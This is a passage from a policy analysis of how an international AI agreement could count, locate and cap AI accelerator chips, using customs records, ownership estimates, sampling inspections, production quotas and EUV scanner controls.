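Customs officers record shipments independently of chip designers and buyers, so their records provide a check on what those companies report. In October 2026, Epoch AI released an explorer that combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced accelerators in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*), so most of the world's supply leaves across one border.

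The American share of the computing power has been 72% since 2022, and it reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips, including those it makes itself, but only 10% of the computing power, so the average accelerator in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. This fits with the effect of export controls. The method will get weaker as Intel and TSMC package more chips outside Taiwan, because an accelerator packaged in Arizona and installed in Texas never passes through customs.

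Analysts can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal around 100,000 accelerators. Smugglers had much more reason to lie to Malaysian officials than to Chinese ones, so the mismatch is consistent with smuggling. It isn't proof, because some of the servers may have held ordinary processors.

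Customs categories are too broad to show whether chips are being diverted. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops, and that Nvidia ships accelerators and graphics cards under the same code. Trade totals have other problems. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and China as separate, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong is counted as an export again. The United States reports importing only $40 billion of chips a year, far less than it must use, presumably because most arrive inside other products.

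Some declarations are false. In October 2026 Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million that a smuggling ring had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The officers linked the ring to five attempts, including one in June with 72 servers. An analyst adding up declared server exports would have missed all of these attempts.

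Searching for individual shipments finds even less. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China in trade records from 2023 to 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million, or less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

Tracing a single machine can be more useful than any of these totals. When a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*. Inspectors with a record of that shipment would know which buyer to question first.

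### Scrap and collusion

Scrap is the easiest place to hide a diversion, because every stage produces some and nobody at the next stage expects to receive it. Data centers also produce scrap when accelerators fail. If owners could write off 3% of 10 million accelerators a year without inspection, they could hide 300,000 chips, which is more than the alarm threshold for the whole world. Inspectors should therefore keep a chip's serial number on the list until they have seen the chip destroyed. They should also keep chips on the list when they go back to the manufacturer for repair, since a repaired chip can return to use under a new owner.

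A financial write-off also doesn't mean that the chips were scrapped. In 2025 AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X accelerators that export rules had stopped it from selling to China. Later that year it obtained licenses, sold some of the accelerators and reversed $360 million of the charge. Epoch AI had to remove those sales from its shipment figures to avoid counting the chips twice. An inspector who had removed the written-down chips from the count as scrap would have undercounted working accelerators.

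Collusion is harder to detect. If a packaging plant hides 10,000 B300s on its own, it has to explain what happened to the 20,000 dies and 80,000 HBM stacks that its suppliers reported delivering. For the counts to match, the foundry and the memory maker would have to omit the same parts from their reports, and the buyer would have to leave the chips it received unreported. For most accelerators today, those companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a government that wanted to falsify the counts along the whole chain would need help from at least one other government. A company that makes the dies, the memory and the package itself would need far fewer accomplices.

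If everyone involved falsifies their reports consistently, the unexplained difference is zero and comparing the reports won't reveal the diversion. Inspectors would then need outside evidence, such as an employee's disclosure, purchasing records for substrates or test equipment that don't fit the declared output, or an accelerator that doesn't appear on any list. A single unlisted chip could be the result of a clerical error, but a batch with consecutive serial numbers would be a good reason to audit every company that handled it.

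## Chips already in use before counting begins

Inspectors at foundries, memory plants and packaging plants can count only what those plants make after the inspectors arrive. Accelerators sold before then may run for years, so an agreement needs a separate count of the existing stock. That stock includes accelerators in data centers and in storage, along with stored parts, such as HBM, that could still go into accelerators.

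### How large the stock is

Output has grown so fast that most of the world's AI computing power is recent. Suppose output grows exponentially at a rate k, and the world now makes P a year. Output t years ago was then P × e^(−kt), and adding up all the past years gives:

stock = P ÷ k

With a doubling time of nine months, or 0.75 years, k is ln 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.92. The stock is therefore P ÷ 0.92, or about 1.1 years of current output.

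Actual sales match this closely. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025. Sales in the final quarter of that period were 3.9 million, or 15.6 million a year, so the stock equaled 1.06 years of output at that rate.

If output kept growing, chips made before the agreement would soon be a small part of the total. A cap on new production would make them matter for much longer. The table shows their share of all computing power if no chips were retired.

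| Years after the start | No cap | Output held at its current level | Output cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 92% |
| 2 | 16% | 35% | 84% |
| 5 | 1% | 18% | 68% |

So the stricter the cap, the more the agreement depends on counting the old chips.

Retirement reduces the stock of chips already in use, but slowly. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because it thinks they make little difference while sales are growing. The formula supports this. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the stock would be only 1% smaller. If 20% of chips left service every year regardless of age, the stock would be P ÷ (k + 0.2), or about 0.9 years of output.

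Retirement would matter more after a cap, but half of the starting stock would be less than nine months old. If chips last five years, only 16% of the starting stock would be retired within three years, and the rest would be retired over the next two years.

Owners might also keep their chips longer than they do now. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Developers switch chips mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt. They would have less reason to switch if an agreement made new chips scarce.

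### Who owns the existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten take their stock figures from Epoch AI's ownership data. They give a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

The stated unit is almost certainly wrong, and the figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's sales data to the end of 2025 include about 3 million chips made for Chinese buyers, with the combined computing power of 1.09 million H100s. The 1.12 million figure is close to that H100-equivalent total but far from the number of chips. The 15.7 million figure also matches Epoch AI's estimates. The five largest owners' 71% share of the 20.2 million is 14.3 million, and adding about 0.55 million for the AI developer xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave,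 which rents out Nvidia chips, gives 15.7 million.

The mistake is easy to make because the number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 was also about 20 million. It matters for inspectors because they have to find physical chips, and in China they would be looking for nearly three per H100-equivalent.

"Traced" is also generous, because Epoch AI relied largely on analysts' estimates of each big buyer's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, such as 21% for Microsoft. Nobody has matched the 15.7 million to serial numbers or buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover where the chips are, and some have more than one owner. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, so an agreement would have to say who declares the chips there.

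However, most of the 3.36 million probably belongs to companies with nothing to hide. Epoch AI thinks that "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia computing power it can't assign. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore, made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025, though many overlap with the neoclouds. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This rough guess is plausible because the median estimate for smuggled chips alone is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

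The ownership totals also exclude Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. They include chips that a company has bought but not installed. CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had about 781,000 running, so inspectors who visited only its working data centers would have missed 8% of what it owned.

These figures are now a year old. The five main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments have since doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI's latest trend suggests, they will total about 33 million in 2026, and the stock at the end of the year will be a little over 50 million. If the seven companies still own 78% of it, others own almost 12 million.

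### Why hidden chips are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would fail first on hidden stocks of chips rather than on new production. They start from the principle that an agreement has to control any group of chips large enough to be used to break it. Governments would have to stop anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips.

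Inspectors know where to look when they monitor data centers or track chip production. If monitoring fails, they can cut a data center's power, and if tracking fails, governments can halt production. Both fallbacks are expensive, but they work for small groups of chips as well as large ones. There is no such fallback if inspectors fail to find hidden chips. As AI methods improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips, so the hidden sites get smaller and look more like ordinary buildings.

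The table gives their analysis of what an outsider could see at three sizes of site.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

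The largest of these sites can be identified by its cooling. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site of 100 H100-equivalents, by contrast, fits in a 12-meter container, and its power use would look like that of a mid-size business with refrigerators, of which the United States has millions.

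Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents and that detection gets much harder below that. The evidence comes from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but the cooling equipment gives an independent reason to expect a limit around that size.

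New chips will change the limit because they need less electricity for the same computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip, which include the rest of the server and network, 10,000 H100s draw about 15 megawatts. The 4,000 B300s that match them in computing power draw only 9 megawatts, which is already below the size at which the classifier worked.

A site at the limit of satellite detection could carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit. Running at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach that threshold in about a day and a half, 1,000 in two weeks, and 100 in about five months. The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but satellites could not find a group that small.

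All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. An owner who is could generate power off the grid to keep the site out of the utility's records. Governments can also refuse to hand over those records or to let surveillance aircraft into their airspace, though they can't stop satellites. Seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of underground fans and compressors, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but aren't practical for searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

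Public searches have so far found only a small part of the stock, even though owners have done little to hide it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of more than 500 systems from public sources and estimated that the dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. A later Epoch AI catalog of very large data centers covers about 15%, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Neither search was meant to be complete, and a government with access to permits and electricity records would find far more.

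Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000 figure comes from one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They say the effects of concealment are very uncertain. Their analysis does not cover legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, what anyone would do about a violation, or gaming cards and other consumer chips.

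Their main conclusion survives most of these gaps, because better intelligence would lower the limit without removing it.

The search would at least be a one-time job. If inspectors tracked all new production, no more chips could reach hidden sites, and the hidden stock would only shrink.

### Building a baseline

Most existing chips would enter the count through declarations. On an agreed date, every owner would list its accelerators by model, serial number and location, including those in storage or awaiting repair. Seven companies own most of the computing power, and they presumably already keep such lists for accounting and maintenance.

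Inspectors would then compare the declarations with the sales records of designers and server makers. Rapid growth in output makes this easier, because the records for half of the computing power are less than nine months old. Older chips that have changed hands several times would be harder to trace. If a designer's records list a chip whose serial number nobody declared, inspectors could start with the last known buyer.

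They would also need to check that the declared chips exist. An owner could send chips to a secret site and keep them on its list. Inspectors can't look at tens of millions of chips, but they can look at a random sample. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed sampling chips for a related purpose, to check what training they had been used for.

If 1% of the declared chips are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. For 300 checks:

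1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, about 300 checks would very probably reveal it, whether the list has one million chips or 30 million. But 1% of 30 million is 300,000 chips. To have the same chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips in a list that long, inspectors would need about 9,000 checks. They would do better to sample each large owner separately, since 300 checks are enough to notice 10,000 chips missing from a list of one million.

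The checks have to be independent. Nvidia's largest racks hold 72 GPUs, and if one chip in a rack is missing, the others may well be missing too. Checking 300 chips in five racks would reveal much less than checking 300 chips in 300 racks. Inspectors should also give little notice, or the owner could move chips to the places they plan to check.

Inspectors should draw some serial numbers from the designers' sales records and ask where those chips are now, because a sample drawn from an owner's declaration can't include chips the owner left out. This would catch an owner who had declared too few chips. It wouldn't catch chips missing from both the sales records and the declaration, and sampling at declared sites won't reveal undeclared sites. To find those chips and sites, governments would have to rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

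### How accurate the count has to be

The accuracy an agreement needs depends on what it does with the existing chips. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and agrees to cut them to 10, but inspectors have missed 5. It ends up with 15, or 50% more than agreed. In general:

excess = share missed ÷ share the country may keep

With the same 5% error, a country that agreed to keep half of its chips would end up with only 10% more than agreed. If it agreed to keep 5%, it would have twice as many as agreed. If it agreed to keep a tenth, inspectors would have to find 99% of the stock to hold the excess to 10%.

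A 5% error in counting existing chips is arguably both attainable and good enough. Companies have so far had little reason to hide most of their chips, so ordinary business records exist. Intelligence agencies could add their own sources, and a government that wanted a deal would try to prove how many chips it had. A modest agreement, such as one that stopped further growth and left existing chips running, could tolerate that error.

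It is less clear whether 5% is attainable. Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and intelligence agencies' estimates of Chinese production may not be much better. China might distrust American companies' records, especially if the two governments were negotiating in a hurry. The American count would probably be more accurate than the Chinese one, because a few publicly traded companies own so many of the chips.

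The same percentage error would also benefit the United States much more than China. Using Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, a 5% error in the American stock would equal 36% of China's entire stock. A 5% error in China's stock would equal less than 1% of America's. China would therefore have good reason to ask for a more accurate count of American chips than it offered of its own.

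The location of the missing chips also matters. Chips missing because of clerical errors across thousands of owners are a nuisance, but the same number in one hidden data center could train a frontier model. Inspectors would do better to aim to limit how large a hidden site could be than to aim for a single percentage of missing chips.

A 5% error would be good enough for a freeze but not for a cut to a tenth. Governments that wanted deep cuts could make them in stages, first to half and then further only as inspectors accounted for more of the missing chips.

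## Setting a production cap and choosing where to apply it

Once inspectors can count accelerators, governments can try to limit them. They would first have to agree on what the limit measures, because chip designers will get as much computing power as they can out of whatever the rules allow.

### What to measure

The simplest unit is a finished chip, but a limit on numbers encourages companies to make each unit better. When Japan limited its car exports to the United States in 1981, its carmakers sent larger and better-equipped cars. Accelerators are improving quickly even without such a limit. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled:

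2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21

The average TPU was 21% more powerful in the third quarter than in the second. These are Broadcom's fiscal quarters, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping a new model, the TPU 8i, in the third quarter. A quota that held the number of TPUs at the second quarter's level would still have let their total computing power rise by about a fifth.

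A limit in H100-equivalents avoids this problem but leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a trained model often depends more on how fast memory can supply data. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do 77% more of this work than a year earlier.

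The newest chips must have improved by more than that. If owners retired no chips, they added 1.6 units of computing power and 3.6 units of agent capacity for every unit of each they had at the start of the year, so the added chips could do 2.25 times as much agent work per H100-equivalent as the old ones. A cap in H100-equivalents would therefore restrain training better than the use of trained models.

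Designers could widen this gap on purpose. About 6.5 of Nvidia's slowed-down H20s make one H100-equivalent, and together they carry 624 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 for an H100.

The table shows how much 8-bit computing power a quota would allow if designers used it for B300s, compared with using the same quota for H100s.

| Unit of the quota | B300s compared with H100s | What the unit encourages |
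|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.5 times as much | More powerful chips |
| Area of logic dies | 1.3 times | Denser manufacturing processes |
| H100-equivalents | The same | More memory and 4-bit speed |
| Gigabytes of HBM | 0.7 times | Less memory per chip |
| TPP | 0.7 times | Less 4-bit speed |

Die area looks fairly stable here, but only because both chips use processes from TSMC's 5-nanometer family. The move to 3 nanometers will fit more circuits into the same area.

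Companies also design chips to fall just outside a definition. The first US performance limits, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had both high computing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. Epoch AI estimates that these two chips made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until late 2023, and the US banned them in October of that year. A cap would need to count chips just below the threshold too, perhaps at their measured speed.

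Even measured speed can understate a chip's capacity if the designer can raise it later. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe an Intel program that switches on features of its Xeon processors after sale, which they see as a model for licensing computing power. The same method would let a designer ship an accelerator with a third of its circuits switched off, so that it used less of the quota, and switch them on the next year. Inspectors should therefore rate a chip as if every working circuit on the die were on, excluding only those the manufacturer has permanently disabled.

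H100-equivalents are probably the best main unit, since governments mostly want to limit computing power. A second limit on total memory bandwidth would catch chips like the H20.

### The level and the period

The main designers are on course to ship about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, they would ship about 83 million in 2027, so freezing output at the 2026 level would put 2027 sales 60% below that projection.

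Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow enough production to replace aging chips and expand modestly. The amount needed for replacement would change a lot from year to year. If chips last five years and the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, a constant limit of 10 million a year would match total retirements over five years but not the retirements in each year. Most of the stock is so new that owners would retire only about 8 million in the first three years while receiving 30 million, so the stock would grow to 72 million. Over the next two years they would retire 42 million and receive 20 million. A replacement cap should therefore follow verified retirements.

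Governments should also choose a base year that has already ended. If companies expect quotas based on future output, they have a reason to produce more before the agreement starts. Even without a rush, quarterly output would double during nine months of negotiation at the current growth rate, and a freeze at that point would set the cap twice as high.

A limit for each calendar year would allow large bursts. TSMC could soon package about 2 million accelerators of the B300's size every month. Under a limit of 10 million a year, companies could make 20 million in ten months without breaking either year's limit, with 10 million from August to December and 10 million from January to May. A limit on any 12 consecutive months would prevent this, and a looser quarterly limit would stop anyone from making the whole year's supply at once.

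Very short quota periods, such as a strict monthly limit, would leave plants idle in one month and short of quota in the next, because designers introduce new models in waves. The start dates of quota periods also have to differ by stage. A foundry finishes a wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, so its quota year should start about 10 weeks before the designers' year.

### Dividing the quota

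Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving production quotas to countries or blocs, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which would divide them among their manufacturers. But a B300 has an American designer, Taiwanese logic dies and usually South Korean memory, so the agreement would have to specify which country's quota it counts against. If each chip counted against the quota of the country that packages it, Taiwan would control nearly all of the world's quota. Production quotas fit companies better, and country quotas make more sense as limits on how many chips each country may receive.

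Allocating the quota in proportion to past sales would be easy but favor the market leaders. Under a cap of 25 million H100-equivalents, based on designers' shares from late 2025, Nvidia would get 16.4 million and Huawei 0.7 million, which China would be unlikely to accept. OpenAI, whose first chips Broadcom began shipping this summer, would get nothing. An auction would let newcomers in, but Nvidia could probably outbid most of them. Some quota could be set aside for new designers, as long as large companies could not collect it through subsidiaries.

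The rules also have to identify one quota holder for each chip design. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has divided TPU work between Broadcom and Taiwan's MediaTek. MediaTek first booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers for the program and might use 150,000 by 2027. Those 150,000 wafers would be enough for roughly 1.5 million to 2.4 million accelerators, depending on their size. A quota based on Broadcom's shipments would not count any of them, so Google should hold the quota for every TPU, whichever partner orders it.

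### Output above the limit

Even a compliant foundry will sometimes exceed its cap, because it starts wafers months before it knows how many dies will work. If it planned for a 70% yield and achieved 75%, it would have 7% more good dies than expected. Destroying the extra dies would be wasteful and would punish the foundry for improving its yield.

A small surplus of chips could go into sealed storage and count against the next period's quota. The agreement would need to limit how much each company could store, or companies would build up a reserve that a government could seize if it left the agreement. Anything over the limit should be destroyed in front of inspectors. For deliberate overproduction, governments could cut a company's future quota by more than one chip for each extra chip it made. If the cut were only one for one, a company could still gain by making its chips early.

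### One cap at four stages

Suppose governments limit the world to 10 million accelerators a year and every one is a B300. That is 25 million H100-equivalents, or about 30% of what companies might otherwise ship in 2027. With a packaging yield of 98%, plants would have to mount 10.2 million packages. These would need 20.4 million good logic dies and 82 million HBM stacks. At 42 good dies per wafer, the foundries would need:

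20,400,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 486,000 wafers

Governments could write any of these numbers into the agreement. The table shows one way companies could get more out of each quota without exceeding it.

| Where the quota applies | Amount for 10 million B300s | Legal response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | 486,000 accelerator wafers | Raise die yield from 70% to 80% | 11.4 million B300s |
| HBM makers | 82 million stacks | Use six stacks per accelerator | 13.3 million accelerators |
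| Packaging plants | 10 million packages | Put four logic dies in each | The computing power of 20 million B300s |
| Designers | 10 million sales | Leave another 700,000 unsold | 10.7 million B300s |

**At foundries**, the quota would have to cover accelerator wafers only. Leading-edge logic production came to about 3.8 million wafers in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and a general limit on it would reduce the supply of phone and laptop chips long before it forced accelerators down to 486,000. A quota on accelerator wafers would instead free capacity that the foundry could use for other chips.

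The easiest way to make more accelerators under a wafer cap is to improve yield, which tends to happen anyway as a process matures. Governments could prevent companies from getting around the cap this way by limiting good dies instead of wafers, though designers could still move to a denser process to fit more computing power on each die. A dishonest company might label accelerator dies as something else, and the most likely evidence would be an undeclared mask set in a scanner's logs. An advantage of a foundry quota is that inspectors could discover a breach a couple of months before the accelerators were ready.

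**An HBM quota** would constrain most accelerators, since 82 million stacks of 36 gigabytes would cost about $44 billion at $15 a gigabyte, more than the whole HBM market in 2025. Designers would respond by using fewer stacks, or none. They could also use faster stacks, since the B300's move about 1 terabyte a second each and the HBM4 standard allows up to 2. The quota would therefore need to limit bandwidth as well as the number of stacks.

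A cap on HBM would do little harm to other products. A few server processors and networking chips use HBM, and governments could exempt them if inspectors followed the stacks into the finished package. Buyers of ordinary memory would gain, since each gigabyte of HBM not made would free enough wafer space for about three gigabytes of DDR5. A breach would probably show up as more base dies than the declared stacks could account for, or as an accelerator containing stacks with unknown serial numbers.

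**A packaging quota** comes closest to limiting accelerators themselves. It would limit production today, since 10 million B300s a year need about 640,000 CoWoS wafers and TSMC could process about 1.5 million a year at its planned rate for the end of 2026. But the number of packages is a poor measure of computing power because packages are getting larger, and a designer might soon put the parts of several current accelerators into one package. Governments would therefore have to count each package toward the quota according to its computing power. Inspectors could do this fairly easily, since every package would already have an entry listing its dies and memory.

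Designers might also switch to Intel's packaging or to wafer-scale chips like those of Cerebras, so the quota would have to cover every method. A quota on accelerators would not affect other products packaged on the same lines, but if it limited CoWoS wafers instead, server processors would have to compete with accelerators for the limited supply of wafers. To exceed the quota, a plant would have to leave packages out of the register and then explain the missing dies and memory.

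**A quota on designers' sales** can use the most accurate measure of speed, and it affects no other products. But the chips already exist when the limit applies, so a designer could store them, as Nvidia did with its H200s, or keep them for its own data centers, as Amazon does. The quota would have to cover every chip a designer receives from final test, whether the designer sells, stores or installs it. This would make it almost a packaging quota, except that the designer is responsible for obeying it. Comparing designers' reports with the packaging register would reveal a breach, though perhaps only after the chips had left the country.

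The packaging stage is the best place to apply the main cap, with chips counted against quotas in H100-equivalents. But a cap there alone would let foundries and memory makers stockpile parts. If they kept making enough for 20 million B300s a year, half of those parts would go into storage. A country that left the agreement could then turn the stored parts into accelerators as quickly as it could build packaging lines. Limits on good dies and HBM, set perhaps 5% above what the capped output needs, would keep these stocks small while allowing for ordinary losses.

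### Limits that governments have written

The AI Diffusion Rule contained the most ambitious quantity limits so far. The United States issued it in January 2025, never enforced it and has since rescinded it. The rule left close allies uncapped and kept arms-embargoed countries under much stricter rules. Each of the remaining countries, most of the world, would have had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that used its allocation on B300s could have bought only about 13,000 chips, with the 8-bit computing power of 33,000 H100s.

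The rule also exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, and did not subtract them from the country's allocation. Thirty buyers who each used the full exemption for one year would have received more than the country's whole three-year allocation. Vetted companies could obtain further allocations of their own. These exceptions made the rule less burdensome for businesses, but they also meant that a country's basic allocation did not set a maximum on the chips it could receive. The rule also limited only where chips went, so Nvidia could have sold the same total by sending more of them to the United States.

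BIS took another approach in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Under the rule, BIS would consider applications to sell China the H200 and similar chips case by case if the exporter met several conditions, including a limit on volume. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B300 exceeds both limits.

The rule's introduction sets this limit at 50% of the product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. In the binding text, the limit is measured in total TPP, and US shipments are counted from the product's launch to the application date. The two versions give the same result for identical chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

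This rule sets a ratio, so it doesn't cap world production. Every two chips sold in the United States allow one more to be sold in China. The limit may hardly rise for an older product like the H200, because American customers have mostly switched to newer models and sales of those don't count toward it. The rule could also give an exporter a reason to keep selling an old chip at home.

Under two other conditions, the exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any American order for its advanced chips and won't divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. The second condition would be hard to check. TSMC makes the H200 on a process closely related to the B300's, so while its lines are full, almost any new H200 wafer uses capacity that could have gone to another chip. Selling H200s already in stock would meet the condition much more easily. An inspector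 would need the foundry's production schedule to tell new production from existing stock, and the designer's certificate doesn't include it.

The testing condition is more useful as a model. An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment before export, though it may test only a representative sample of the chips. It measures TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of links to other chips, and memory capacity. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. A production cap in H100-equivalents would need the same kind of test, ideally run by laboratories that both rival governments trust.

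Al Ramiah and colleagues go further than either rule by proposing to cap production. Chipmakers would need a license to manufacture above a set threshold, and authorities could adjust quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. A company that exceeded its quota could face fines or lose its license or its access to lithography machines and design software. Fines and cuts in future quota are more credible threats than closing a large foundry, because closure would also cut off the foundry's phone and car customers.

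The precedents for a production cap are helpful partly because of their flaws. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets production quotas for controlled drugs according to projected legitimate need, but nobody has a comparable measure of how many accelerators the world needs. The oil exporters' group OPEC adjusts its members' output targets, and members have often exceeded them. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 paid American farmers to plant less, but they could leave their worst fields empty and put more fertilizer on the rest. A foundry with a wafer quota would similarly try to get more usable chips from each wafer.

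### The economic case against a cap

Demand for computing power is already growing faster than supply, and a cap would widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The same article cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. A strict cap would remove some of that investment, but the loss to the US economy would be smaller than these figures suggest because much of the money pays for imported equipment.

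A cap might also restrict the wrong users. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the top labs. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock, which tripled in 2025. If the total stopped growing, a lab with 10% of it could still double its share by outbidding universities, hospitals and small companies. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing for a while under a cap meant to slow them. This is a strong objection to using a cap alone. Governments could reserve some chips for particular uses, or limit training runs directly, as Scher and colleagues propose.

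The effect of a cap on chip companies is less clear than critics suggest. If designers sold a third fewer accelerators at a 50% higher price, their revenue would stay the same and their costs would fall. A cap could even make the leading designers richer at their customers' expense. Governments could take some of that gain by auctioning production permits. If scarcity added $10,000 to the value of each accelerator, auctioning 10 million permits a year could raise about $100 billion annually, which governments could use to compensate smaller buyers or the plants that lost business.

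Supporters can also point out that existing chips would keep running and new ones would keep improving, so services could expand even if computing power did not. But the improvements that reduce the cap's economic cost would also let AI use keep growing, and if a government tightened the cap to offset them, that cost would return.

The hardest drawback to avoid is the drop in investment in new plants that Sastry and colleagues expect from a quota. Governments could pay companies to keep spare plants ready, but those plants would also let a country that left the agreement increase production quickly, which is one of the main dangers a cap is meant to reduce.

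## EUV lithography: limiting capacity and denying access

A country that wanted spare leading-edge plants ready for when it left an agreement would need EUV scanners, which only ASML sells. Governments could limit total sales of these machines or deny them to particular countries. Denying access has a much better record. A limit on total sales would take years to affect accelerators and would also reduce the supply of all other advanced chips.

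### What a scanner does and where the scanners are

Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires light with a very short wavelength. In an EUV scanner, a laser hits droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, in a vacuum, onto a reflective mask and then onto the wafer. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3-nanometer wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, of which about 20 need EUV. Cheaper deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the rest.

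ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, records sales of 44 EUV scanners in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer detail but covers half as much area per exposure. A die as large as the B300's would need two High-NA exposures stitched together.

ASML planned to increase production from 65 standard scanners in 2026 to about 85 in 2027. In July it was looking into adding another 30% for 2028, to reach about 110 a year, and by October it was looking for ways to go beyond that, Nordqvist reported. In March, Patel had expected production to reach only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade.

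Patel put the number of EUV scanners already in place at 250 to 300. The top of that range is more likely, since ASML's sales from 2018 to 2025 add up to about 300. Most are in Taiwan and South Korea, with others in the United States, Japan and Ireland.

These machines would be easy to register. Each costs $300 million to $400 million, weighs as much as a large airliner and draws more than a megawatt of power. ASML delivers every one and sends engineers to assemble it. The owner depends on ASML for software and spare parts, including the light-collecting mirror, which wears out. ASML has reportedly told officials that it could disable TSMC's scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan. There are so few machines that inspectors could visit every one each year.

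### Why scanners can't count accelerators

According to Patel, a scanner exposes about 75 wafers an hour in practice and runs about 90% of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

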